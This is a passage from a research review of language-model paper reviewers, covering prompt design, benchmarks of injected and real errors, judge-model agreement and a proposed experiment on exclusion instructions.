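A specialist should also decide whether a design fault changes the conclusion. Gemini criticised a microscopy paper for using a simplified model of the microscope's tip to calculate the properties of very thin materials. The scientist agreed that the paper should have used a more accurate method, but expected this to reduce the margin of error without overturning the main findings.

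A second model is a poor substitute for the specialist. Kim and colleagues had three newer models rate the same 908 criticisms. On significance, the models agreed with the scientists 54% to 65% of the time, which is close to the 59.9% agreement between the scientists themselves. But the models agreed with one another 85% to 89% of the time, so a second model would often approve a criticism that the first had exaggerated.

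## Writing the instruction: how wording and scope change what the model does

Bianchi and colleagues do not report running their checker without its instruction to ignore certain topics. Other researchers have varied other parts of a prompt, such as how much of the review it covers, which guidelines it contains, how strict it is and how many criticisms it allows. None of these experiments compares the same prompt with and without a list of topics to ignore, but they do show which kinds of wording change a model's behaviour.

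### One prompt for each kind of error

The AAAI pipeline used a separate prompt for each of five parts of a review. One part, "story", covers the problem a paper addresses, the gap it claims to fill and its main contribution. Biswas and colleagues used their SPECS benchmark, which has a type of injected error for each part, to test whether separate prompts helped. GPT-5.4 edited the source files of 120 papers from AAAI's 2025 meeting to produce 783 altered papers, each with one injected error. A model reviewed every altered paper with a single general prompt, and the pipeline reviewed it with the five targeted prompts. A judge model then decided whether each review had identified the error.

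The table shows the share of errors found. "Targeted prompt" is the prompt written for that type of error, and "full pipeline" is the final review compiled from all five.

| Type of error | Errors | General prompt | Targeted prompt | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
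| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

Targeted prompts found more errors of every type, but the gain was smallest for correctness, at 8.3 percentage points. This was also the only gain that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.058). The gains for story and significance were 31.4 and 27.3 points.

This counts against the idea that focus helps most on objective questions. Correctness had less room to improve, because the general prompt already found 61.1% of those errors, but adjusting for this changes little. The targeted prompt reduced missed errors by 21% for correctness, compared with 18% for presentation, 32% for evaluations, 37% for significance and 48% for story. Models probably look for technical faults anyway, so telling them to do so adds little.

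The targeted prompts differed from the general one in more than scope. Each stage could use the results of earlier stages, the evaluations and correctness stages could run Python, and the significance stage could search the web, which may account for much of its gain. The story stage gives the cleanest comparison because it came first and had no tools. It also gained the most, so narrowing the scope probably does help a model find more errors of the chosen kind. The correctness stage had Python and three sets of earlier results but found only 12 more errors than the general prompt (100 compared with 88).

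The full pipeline found 110 of the 144 correctness errors, ten more than the correctness prompt alone. The extra errors came from either the other stages or the final revision. For significance, the targeted prompt found 82 errors, but only 69 appeared in the final review. Merging several passes into one report can drop real errors, so it is safer to keep the flags from each pass.

SPECS measures only recall. A prompt that made the model list twice as many criticisms could find more of the injected errors but also raise many more false alarms, and recall would reflect only the improvement. The figures therefore don't establish that a focused reviewer is more trustworthy.

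A targeted prompt tells the model where to look, whereas an exclusion instruction tells it what not to report. A model could follow an exclusion instruction by examining everything as before and deleting some of its comments, without the extra attention that seems to have helped in SPECS.

### Guidelines and scoring rules

Designers often paste a conference's reviewing guidelines into the prompt. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, tested this on 1,500 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored each paper from 1 to 10. The researchers compared these scores with the average human score using the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference across papers. A lower RMSE means closer agreement.

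The models received either no guidelines or those of NeurIPS, ICLR or ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a reviewing service for language technology conferences. ChatGPT also rewrote each set of guidelines as short instructions, which served as a second version.

| | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 3.06 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
| ARR, official text | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.32 |
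| NeurIPS, official text | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 |
| ICLR, official text | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.89 |
| ARR, rewritten | 2.97 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| NeurIPS, rewritten | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.32 |
| ICLR, rewritten | 2.99 | 3.05 | 3.09 |

In Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada's results, the official NeurIPS text produced the lowest error for all three models. Guidelines reduced the error in 16 of 18 comparisons. The two exceptions were for Qwen3-30B, whose error was slightly higher with the official ARR text (3.18) and the rewritten NeurIPS text (3.08) than with no guidelines (3.06). These exceptions contradict their statement that guidelines consistently reduced the error for every model.

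Part of that improvement may have nothing to do with the guidelines. The prompts that contained them also explained the scale, with 8 meaning "accept" and 3 meaning "weak reject", while the prompt without guidelines only asked for a rating from 1 to 10. RMSE is sensitive to this kind of help because it combines two things:

RMSE² = (average difference)² + variance of the differences

A model that gave every paper 3 points more than people did would rank the papers perfectly and still have an RMSE of 3. If an explanation of the scale made the model stricter, its RMSE would fall without the model judging individual papers any better.

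Every prompt with guidelines included the labels, so the labels can't explain the differences between the sets of guidelines. When ChatGPT rewrote the guidelines, their ranking changed completely. The NeurIPS guidelines went from best to worst for all three models, although ChatGPT was supposed to preserve their content. This may be because the rewritten version calls for separate grades for quality, clarity, significance and originality but doesn't describe the overall scores. Designers can't assume that a paraphrase of a tested prompt will perform like the original.

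The researchers also tried fixed scoring rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro read 30 human reviews and turned their recurring points into a checklist of good and bad features. In one condition, the models used the checklist as general guidance. In the other, they had to add a point for each good feature and subtract one for each bad feature, and software converted the total to the 10-point scale. With a checklist based on the reviews ranked highest by the researchers' criteria, the point system raised the RMSE from 3.22 to 4.42 for Qwen3-30B, from 3.13 to 4.26 for DeepSeek and from 3.48 to 4.57 for Qwen3-32B.

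This doesn't test the effect of restricting a model to explicit criteria, though it may look like evidence against doing so. The checklist asked whether a paper tackles "a significant and timely problem" and whether its contribution is incremental, which are the subjective questions that a restriction would remove. The point system changed only how the model combined its answers, by giving every item the same weight.

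Agreement with human scores is also the wrong measure of success for an error checker, because those scores depend partly on novelty and importance. A reviewer that judged only correctness could be right about every equation and still match them poorly. The experiment does suggest that adding up flags is a bad way to produce an overall score, because a missing definition would then count as much as an invalid proof.

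### Whether models keep to the criteria they receive

An exclusion instruction works only if the model follows it. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments by Hu and colleagues in which models often judged text by their own understanding of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. The models also confused separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite Feuer and colleagues, who reached similar conclusions and found that models gave some criteria more weight than others without being told to.

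If reviewers behave the same way, an exclusion instruction could change what a model reports without changing what influences its verdicts. A model told to ignore writing quality might not mention clumsy sentences but still be quicker to doubt a proof when the explanation around it is clumsy. The flags would not reveal this, so a designer would have to give the model a well-written and a badly written version of the same proof and compare its verdicts.

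Researchers contribute to the problem when they define criteria loosely. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three studies that used the same set of human fluency ratings to test models. The raters had judged whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One study gave the model the raters' instructions but described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Another used its own definition, and the third gave none. A prompt that uses the phrase "objective error" should define it, because the phrase is no clearer on its own than "fluency".

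Models can add conditions even to precise, objective criteria. Peng, Qi and colleagues tested this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) using RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 yes-or-no checks in which a model reads a long document and decides whether it meets one stated requirement. About two thirds of the checks concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words). The rest concern logs of AI agents writing software, which average 49,400 tokens. The researchers left out requirements that were subjective or impossible to verify. Two groups of people independently labelled the remaining ones and agreed on 90.4% of them.

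Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on the research reports (94.7), and GPT-5.4 scored highest on the coding logs (89.4). The score is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on requirements the document meets and on those it doesn't, so guessing scores 50. Human labels scored about the same (94.5 and 90.5) before the two groups settled their disagreements.

Peng and colleagues found that leading models made two main kinds of mistakes. Models accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, or they demanded something the requirement didn't mention. In one case, a report described filters that stop a coding assistant from copying public code. Claude Opus 4.7 ruled that the report failed the requirement because it didn't call the filters a "necessary mitigation measure". In another, the requirement explicitly called for output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro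 approved English output because the user had written in English.

These were checks on AI-written text, but a paper reviewer could make the same kinds of mistake. A reviewer that added its own conditions might report a symbol as undefined because its definition appears in a sentence instead of a notation table.

Kim and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from paper review itself. They instructed the models to report only significant issues, to leave out "minor or cosmetic issues" and to return an empty review if a paper had no significant problems. Scientists still considered 396 of the models' 1,166 correct criticisms (34%) to be only marginally significant or not significant. Every review by the models contained at least two criticisms.

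Neither figure proves that the models failed to follow the instruction. The scientists often disagreed about significance, so a model may have followed it but judged a point differently. Every paper may also have had two serious problems. The same scientists rated 47% of the best human reviewers' correct criticisms below "significant", but those reviewers had not received the models' prompt. The instruction may have reduced the number of minor points, but it didn't eliminate them.

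### Strict wording, several questions at once and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues also varied the prompt, testing six models on a fifth of RuVerBench. A strict prompt told the model to answer "yes" only if the document met the requirement explicitly and completely, while a flexible one told it to accept equivalent wording. The table shows how each changed the score compared with the default prompt. The models are listed from highest to lowest score on the coding logs.

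| Model | Reports, strict | Reports, flexible | Coding logs, strict | Coding logs, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −4.0 | +1.8 | −9.2 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.5 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | −2.9 | +2.4 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +1.0 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.6 | −2.5 | +8.5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.4 | −0.7 | +11.8 | −5.2 |

The results on the coding logs only partly support the researchers' conclusion that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. The two weakest models gained the most from the strict prompt, but Kimi, the strongest of the six, lost 9.2 points.

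Some of these changes may be noise. Only 145 of the 843 coding checks have "no" as the right answer. If the subset kept that proportion, it contained about 29 such checks, or around seven in each of the four categories that make up the score. Changing the verdict on one of them would then move the overall score by nearly 2 points. There is still no sign that strict wording helps in general, so a designer should test it on the model that will do the reviewing. The experiment didn't include the three leading proprietary models.

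Checking several requirements in one call had a much larger effect. On the coding logs, every model lost accuracy when it checked four or five requirements together. With five, Kimi's score fell by 19.7 points and GLM-5.1's by 35.4. On the research reports, checking four per call lowered scores by at most 1.9 points, and one model improved slightly. Checking three lowered most models' scores more than checking four, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

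The main text of a research paper is probably closer in length to the reports. The papers in Kim and colleagues' study averaged 8,820 words, or perhaps 12,000 tokens, though supplementary files and code can make the material much longer. A designer could reasonably combine a few checks that need only the main text, but should give the model one question at a time when it must read code.

Judging several flags in the same conversation also risks letting one judgement influence the next. Kim and colleagues had a model rate all the criticisms of each paper in one session. In one case, the model correctly rejected some of a human reviewer's comments because they seemed to be about a different paper. It then rejected the reviewer's other comments in almost identical words, including some about heat and electric current that did concern the paper. The researchers suggest rating each criticism independently,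 which for an error checker means giving the verifier one flag per call.

Designers also try to improve accuracy by asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer. If a model has a probability p of being right on a given item and its answers are independent, the probability that a majority of three votes is right is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.8, this comes to 0.90. If p is 0.3, it comes to 0.22, so voting makes an answer that is usually wrong even more likely to be wrong. The overall benefit of voting depends on which kind of item is more common.

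In RuVerBench, most of the benefit of voting came from the first three to five votes. Five votes changed scores on the coding logs by between −0.1 and +4.3 points and on the reports by between −0.1 and +1.1. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points on the coding logs with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. It was usually wrong on about 20% of its items, and as votes were added, its occasional right answers on them were gradually outvoted.

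A different model may be more useful as a second opinion on factual requirements, where leading models seem to make more mistakes that other models don't share and so might catch. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding logs. In contrast, models agreed strongly on the significance of criticisms and the quality of literature reviews.

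### How many criticisms to allow

A limit on the number of criticisms keeps a review short, but it can also exclude real errors. Each paper in Bianchi and colleagues' recall test contained six injected errors, so with a limit of five, even a perfect reviewer could have reported only five of them (83%).

Kim and colleagues used PeerReview Bench, an automated benchmark they built from the scientists' ratings of 78 papers, to test two limits. Recall is the share of good human criticisms (correct, significant and well supported) that the automated reviewer also raises. Precision is the share of the automated reviewer's criticisms that a judge model rates as good by the same standard. The table compares two versions of the researchers' reviewer running on GPT-5.4, a third running on Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAIReview, a separate public service that also uses Claude Opus 4.7.

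| Reviewer | Limit | Criticisms per paper | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.60 | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 7.35 | 95.5% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 4.73 | 71.5% | 39.0% |
| OpenAIReview | None | 18.64 | 57.6% | 41.0% |

Raising the limit from 5 to 15 increased GPT-5.4's recall by more than half with no loss of measured precision. The model didn't reach the limit of 15, or even the limit of 5, although it could evidently find about seven criticisms per paper that the judge would usually accept. This suggests that the limit also affects how selective the model is, so even a limit it rarely reaches can keep it from reporting real errors.

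The precision figures are uncertain. Under the same limit of five, scientists passed an average of 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms on all three tests, compared with 88.9% for the benchmark's judge. Kim and colleagues found that their judge was too lenient towards technically detailed criticisms from AI reviewers. GPT-5.4's precision was already 93.8% under the lower limit, so a lenient judge could easily have missed a decline in quality under the higher one. The researchers also tested the higher limit on only one model.

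Longer reviews aren't always better. Of the two reviewers based on Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAIReview made about four times as many criticisms per paper as the other, yet its recall was only 2 points higher and its precision was 14 points lower. The systems also differ in their prompts and software, so OpenAIReview's lack of a limit on criticisms may not be the cause. For an error checker, it is reasonable to set a high limit or none, and to control quality by requiring proof for each flag.

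### A model instruction

The table contains an instruction that a designer could adapt, with the evidence for each line. "Partial" means an experiment tested something close to the line. "Indirect" means related findings support it. "Known problem" means researchers have documented the fault the line addresses, but the studies discussed here don't test whether the line prevents it.

| Instruction to the model | Evidence | Basis |
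|---|---|---|
| Report objective errors only. An objective error is a mistake that a calculation, a proof or a quotation can establish. Do not add requirements of your own. | Known problem | Models replace criteria with their own versions (Peng and colleagues) |
| In this pass, check only the derivations and proofs. | Partial | Targeted prompts found more errors in SPECS, but the gain was smallest for correctness and false alarms were not counted |
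| Do not comment on style, on how new or important the idea is, or on whether there are enough experiments or baselines. | None | Experts often disagree on these questions, and leaving them out shortens the report |
| If the paper or its code proves a fault in the experimental design, such as the use of test data in training, report it. | Indirect | Models that were free to discuss design found faults of this kind (Kim and colleagues) |
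| For each error, give the page and the equation, table or line number. Quote the passage and show why it is wrong. | Indirect | Scientists agreed more about the correctness of the models' criticisms, which came with quotations |
| Before reporting that something is missing, search the whole paper and its appendices. | Known problem | Scientists often complained that models had overlooked something in the paper |
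| Compare each formula with the image of the page, because the extracted text may contain mistakes. | Known problem | Extraction errors caused false alarms in Bianchi and colleagues' checker |
| Report every error that meets this standard. | Partial | A higher limit raised GPT-5.4's recall |
| If you find no errors, write "No errors found". | None | Kim and colleagues allowed empty reviews, but no model returned one |
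| Do not give the paper a score. | Indirect | Adding up points made scores less like human ones (Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada) |

The studies above provide no evidence that excluding topics from the review helps, so the instruction excludes only a few specific questions rather than "experimental design" as a whole.

To cover a whole paper, the designer would run the instruction several times, changing only the line that names the checks. One pass might cover derivations and proofs, another the agreement between text and tables, and a third the code. A verifier, preferably a different model, would then check each flag against the original PDF in a separate call.

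## Testing whether the restriction works

Tests on papers with known errors measure how reliably models find objective mistakes, but measuring the effect of the exclusion instruction takes a different kind of experiment.

### Tests of 2025 models

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested ten models on SPOT, a set of 91 real errors in 83 recent papers from ten fields. The papers' own authors had acknowledged every error, publishing corrections for 59 and retracting the paper over the other 32. Each model received a paper's text and images and had to list every error and its location. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%.

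Recall depended heavily on the kind of error, even among objective errors. Over four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs at least once, but none of the 27 duplicated or manipulated images. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the image errors and less than 5% of the mathematical ones.

Son and colleagues ran each model eight times and report that the models rarely found the same errors again. On average, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in a single run and 37.8% in at least one of four runs. If it had found the same errors every time, the second figure would also be 18.4%. If every error had the same 18.4% chance of being found in each run, independently of the other runs, the second figure would be 1 − (1 − 0.184)⁴ = 56%. The actual figure is about halfway between these two, so o3 found some errors fairly dependably and others only occasionally.

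Some of o3's false alarms looked like ordinary contradictions. For example, it flagged a materials science paper for giving an optimal acid concentration of 0.006 to 0.016 M but using 0.2 M in the experiments. The first figure was the acid's concentration in the final mixture, and the second was its concentration before mixing.

The precision of 6.1% is probably too low, because Son and colleagues counted every flag as false unless it matched one of the 91 known errors. Based on its recall and precision, o3 raised about 315 flags, or nearly four per paper, while the average paper had only 1.1 known errors. Even if o3 had found all 91, its precision would have been 29%. Son and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that the papers contained other real errors, because experts who checked the flags on two papers confirmed only one additional error, a wrong unit. But when Bianchi and colleagues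 validated the Paper Correctness Checker, they confirmed an average of 4.4 mistakes per paper, so a published paper can evidently contain several errors that nobody has listed.

The second large test from 2025, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), used language models to create the errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro altered machine learning papers so that one of each paper's main claims no longer held, producing 713 pairs of a paper and an error. Five models then ranked the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 had the right passage among its first three guesses 19.2% of the time and among its first ten 39.1% of the time. The other four models found the right passage within ten guesses between 19.8% and 35.2% of the time.

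### Tests of later models

Newer models have done much better on injected errors. Zubeldia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, with a long, detailed prompt, detected 61.3% of the errors they had injected into astrophysics papers and 81.1% of those in machine learning papers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, injected errors into papers in eight subjects, including econometrics and genomics. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of them with a single prompt. It found 71.6% as part of OpenAIReview, which reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions, equations and claims.

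The result was similar in psychology. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten papers, and GPT-5.5 found 71 of them. It made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Litvak did not check whether the comments about anything other than the inserted errors were right, so the model's precision is unknown.

Combining different models helped in both studies. Six models running in OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the errors in Nguyen and colleagues' study, and all the systems in Litvak's study combined found 93 of the 100 errors. Running the same model three times found no additional errors in Litvak's study, although repeated runs of o3 on SPOT did find more.

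All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. Without these statements, a careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had measured other things and left them out, but no system raised this question. An omission leaves no passage to quote, so requiring a quotation for every flag could make omissions even harder to report.

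Results are less encouraging on real errors than on injected ones. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested one review system on both. The system uses Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, to read each paper three times before writing a full review. The researchers injected 1,164 contradictions into 257 AI papers and graded each by its distance from the paper's main claims. When the system wrote four reviews per paper, it caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims in at least one review, and the share fell for less central ones. On papers that authors had withdrawn because of real errors, the system identified exactly the error the authors had described in only 16.1% of cases, or 26.1% if similar criticisms also counted.

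### Why the figures differ

Model progress explains part of the spread, but the tests also differ in where the errors came from and what counted as finding one. The table shows the best individual system in each test.

| Test | Errors | Reviewer | Counted as found if | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real | o3 | The location and description match | 21.1% |
| Zhang and Abernethy | Real, in 245 withdrawn papers | o3 | Two judge models see the same problem in up to five flags | 48.2% |
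| Teo and colleagues | Real, in withdrawn papers | Claude Sonnet 4 system | One judge model sees the same problem | 16.1% |
| Teo and colleagues | Injected into main claims | Claude Sonnet 4 system | Any of four reviews identifies it | Over 70% |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 injected | GPT-5 | The passage is among ten guesses | 39.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Injected, eight subjects | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | A comment flags the altered passage | 71.6% |
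| Litvak | 100 injected | GPT-5.5 | A judge model finds a precise match | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 injected, machine learning | GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | Most of three judge models agree | 81.1% |

Injected errors can be easier to find because they don't fit the text around them. When Teo and colleagues had people read 50 of their injected contradictions, 34% didn't follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences. The paper's authors have usually missed a real error through several readings. The withdrawn papers also came mostly from mathematics and physics, while Teo and colleagues' system was designed for machine learning papers, so the source of the errors may not explain the whole gap.

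How hard an injected error is to find also depends on the person who writes it. Litvak discarded a first set of errors because the models found almost all of them, then wrote subtler ones. GPT-5.5's recall of 71% therefore depends as much on the errors chosen as on the model's ability. In *SciReview*, domain experts inject errors that are meant to look natural and have serious consequences, which should be more realistic than errors written by a model. Tests that use real errors are also biased, because they can include only errors that somebody noticed.

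The choice of judge can matter even more. Zhang and Abernethy asked o3 for up to five critical problems in each of 245 withdrawn papers, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 itself compare the answers with the authors' reasons for withdrawal. Gemini judged that o3 had found the error in 80.4% of the papers, compared with 50.2% when o3 was the judge. Both judges counted the error as found in 48.2%. Estimated precision also fell, from 55.0% with Gemini as the judge to 36.9% with o3 and 29.5% when both had to agree.

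Gemini was often too generous in accepting matches. In one case, a reviewer had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation in a paper withdrawn over an error in equation 13. Gemini judged it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation. A strict judge can also be wrong. Another paper was withdrawn because of a flaw in Lemma 9. Teo and colleagues' system had written that the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 was not convincingly established, but their judge did not accept this as an exact match.

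Human reviews don't provide a reliable list of errors either. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) used language models to sort comments from human reviews of 3,900 machine learning papers into 23 topics. A single reviewer covered 5.1 topics on average, and all the reviewers of a paper together covered 9.2. An error flagged by an automated reviewer may therefore be real even if no human reviewer raised it. In 75.7% of the papers, the authors disputed at least one criticism and the meta-review, a senior reviewer's summary of the discussion, appeared to support them. Deng and colleagues removed such criticisms and compared models with people only on topics that the human reviewers had covered. They concluded that the models' criticisms were still correct less often than people's.

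### Margins of error for the checker

The validation of the Paper Correctness Checker avoided some of these problems, because people examined each flag directly. The result still has a margin of error. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed 263 of 316 flags, and the usual formula gives:

- standard error = √(0.832 × 0.168 / 316) = 0.021
- 95% interval = 0.832 ± 1.96 × 0.021, or about 79% to 87%

This calculation assumes the 316 flags are independent, but they came from only 60 papers. If the checker misreads a paper's notation, several of its flags on that paper may be wrong for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flags per paper and ρ is the correlation between flags on the same paper. With 5.3 flags per paper and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the interval widens to about 78% to 89%. The interval covers only sampling error,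 so it does not show whether the annotators were too generous.

Precision and recall can also be combined to estimate how many mistakes a paper really contains. The number of correct flags equals flags × precision, and it also equals real mistakes × recall. Therefore:

real mistakes per paper = flags × precision / recall = 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 = 6.5

The recall figure is the less certain of the two. With 90 injected errors, its margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points either way, even assuming the errors are independent. A recall of 50% would give 7.8 mistakes per paper, and 70% would give 5.5.

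The estimate also assumes that the checker finds real mistakes as often as injected ones. If it found only 30% of real mistakes, the average paper would contain about 13. Teo and colleagues' results suggest that its recall could fall this far.

A third assumption is that precision is the same in all papers as in those with a potentially substantive flag, where it was measured. Those papers contain about 31% of all flags. If precision on the remaining flags were 70%, overall precision would be 74% and the estimate would fall from 6.5 to 5.8 mistakes per paper. Errors in these assumptions can make the estimate too high or too low, so it is a rough guide and not a lower bound.

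### Two effects of a restriction

A restriction can raise precision without making the model any better at finding mistakes. Suppose an unrestricted reviewer raises 100 flags:

| Type of flag | Flags | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 60 | 50 | 83% |
| Subjective | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 74 | 74% |

Removing the subjective flags raises precision from 74% to 83%, but the 60 objective flags do not change, and the review loses 24 valid criticisms. This is a composition effect, which the designer could get without any exclusion instruction by sorting the flags afterwards and deleting the subjective ones.

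A focus effect would change the objective flags themselves. A model that didn't have to assess novelty might check derivations more carefully, and so make fewer false objections or find more mistakes. Only this effect would support the claim that restricting a model to objective questions makes it more reliable at answering them.

A change in the mix of flags can also lower precision. Zubeldia and colleagues tested three models with both a one-sentence request for a referee report and a detailed 978-line prompt. On unaltered machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with the short prompt, of which 12 (9%) were clearly false, and 69 with the detailed prompt, of which 9 (13%) were. Flags about general issues, such as inconsistencies between methods and results, were rarely wrong, and the detailed prompt removed about half of them across the three models.

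Mathematical flags were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Part of this gap may come from differences in how the flags were checked, since Zubeldia and colleagues used algebra software for the mathematical ones and a panel of language models for the general ones. Still, a reviewer restricted to mathematics, the clearest example of an objective subject, could have lower precision than one with a wider task.

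The same experiment offers some evidence on whether the restriction helps a model focus on objective errors. All the injected errors were objective, so a change in the share that a model found can't be due to a different mix of objective and subjective errors. The table shows that share for each prompt.

| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
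|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Recall rose in all six comparisons, although GPT-5.5 barely improved on astrophysics. But the detailed prompt also explained how to check each kind of claim, as well as narrowing the task. When Zubeldia and colleagues tried each prompt with Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, it wrote 21 multi-line scripts to check the astrophysics papers with the detailed prompt and none with the short one. The gains may well come from the checking instructions rather than the restriction.

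Comparing separate studies can be misleading here because they use different models. When Zhang and Abernethy asked o3 directly for critical problems in withdrawn papers, it found the known error in 50.2% of cases. Teo and colleagues' system, which wrote full reviews, found it in 16.1%, also with o3 as the judge. But when Zhang and Abernethy made the same request to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is closer to the model in Teo and colleagues' system, it found the error in only 12.2% of papers from the PDF and 26.5% from the source text. The choice of model, rather than asking only about errors, could therefore explain the whole difference between the two studies.

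OpenAIReview's prompt also includes a short instruction to skip matters such as formatting. Nguyen and colleagues compare the whole system with a single prompt, so the effect of this instruction alone is unknown. Users of the public version still complained most often about false positives and nitpicks.

Automated reviewers might judge correctness better if they judged nothing else. Xi and colleagues cite research suggesting that human reviewers can judge each criterion less well when they judge several at once. In the SPECS experiment, however, narrower prompts helped least with correctness.

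### The missing experiment

None of these studies runs the same reviewer with and without an exclusion instruction. The experiment would not be complicated:

1. Choose papers that are newer than the model's training data, so that it can't have seen them or any later corrections.
2. Write two prompts that differ only in the exclusion instruction. Both should ask for objective errors and define the term.
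3. Run both prompts on every paper, using the same version of the model and the same files. Repeat each run about five times, because the flags will vary.
4. Make copies of some papers with injected errors, and run both prompts on those too. Include faults in experimental design that the text can prove, such as the use of test data in training.
5. Put all the flags from the unaltered papers into one list in random order and in the same format. Merge duplicates, so that a flag raised under both prompts gets a single verdict.
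6. Have two experts judge each flag without knowing which prompt produced it. They should first decide whether it concerns an objective question, then whether it is correct.

The main comparison is between the objective flags from the two prompts. Any difference in their precision, or in the share of injected errors found, may be a focus effect. Comparing all the flags would mix in the composition effect. If the reviewer includes a verifier, the researchers should record the flags before and after it runs, because a good verifier could hide a difference between the prompts.

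Human experts are worth the expense for judging precision. Zhang and Abernethy's two judge models differed by 18 percentage points on the precision of the same reviewer, a larger difference than an exclusion instruction is likely to make. Matching a review to a known injected error is easier. The three judge models in Zubeldia and colleagues' study all agreed in 93.5% of cases, although a person checked the matches for only one paper.

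The number of flags needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between precisions p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, each prompt needs about this many objective flags:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 75% and 83%, this gives 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.1411) / 0.0064, or about 400 flags per prompt. Clustering raises this to about 560 flags, or 113 papers, if each paper has five objective flags and flags on the same paper have a correlation of 0.1. Using the same papers for both prompts should reduce the number somewhat. Repeated runs make the result for each paper more precise, but they can't replace additional papers, because a model often repeats its own mistakes. Detecting a difference between 80% and 83% would take about 2,600 flags per prompt, even without clustering.

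Comparing recall takes fewer cases because both prompts are tested on the same injected errors. If 15% of the errors are found only with one prompt and 5% only with the other, about 155 errors would be enough to detect the difference, again before adjusting for clustering.

The possible results would lead to different decisions:

| Objective flags with the exclusion instruction | Likely explanation | What a designer should do |
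|---|---|---|
| Same precision, same recall | Composition effect only | Use the instruction or delete subjective flags afterwards |
| Higher precision, same or higher recall | Focus effect | Keep the instruction |
| Higher precision, lower recall | The model has become more cautious | Decide whether false alarms or missed errors cost more |
| Lower recall on provable design faults | The instruction suppresses real errors | Name these faults as exceptions, then test again |

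## Severity, and what to leave to human reviewers

Even when an automated reviewer reports only objective errors, how much each error matters is still a subjective judgement. Bianchi and colleagues' checker makes this judgement automatically when its verifier marks some flags as potentially substantive.

### How far the checker and people agree on severity

Bianchi and colleagues rated the severity of the 263 mistakes they had confirmed. They classed 86 as substantive and the checker classed 76 as substantive, with 62 mistakes in both groups. That leaves 24 that only the researchers classed as substantive, 14 that only the checker did, and 163 that neither did.

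| | People: substantive | People: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker: substantive | 62 | 14 | 76 |
| Checker: minor | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| Total | 86 | 177 | 263 |

The checker and the people agreed on 225 of the 263 mistakes, or 85.6%. Cohen's kappa then follows from the formula given earlier:

- chance agreement = (76/263 × 86/263) + (187/263 × 177/263) = 0.573
- kappa = (0.856 − 0.573) / (1 − 0.573) = 0.66

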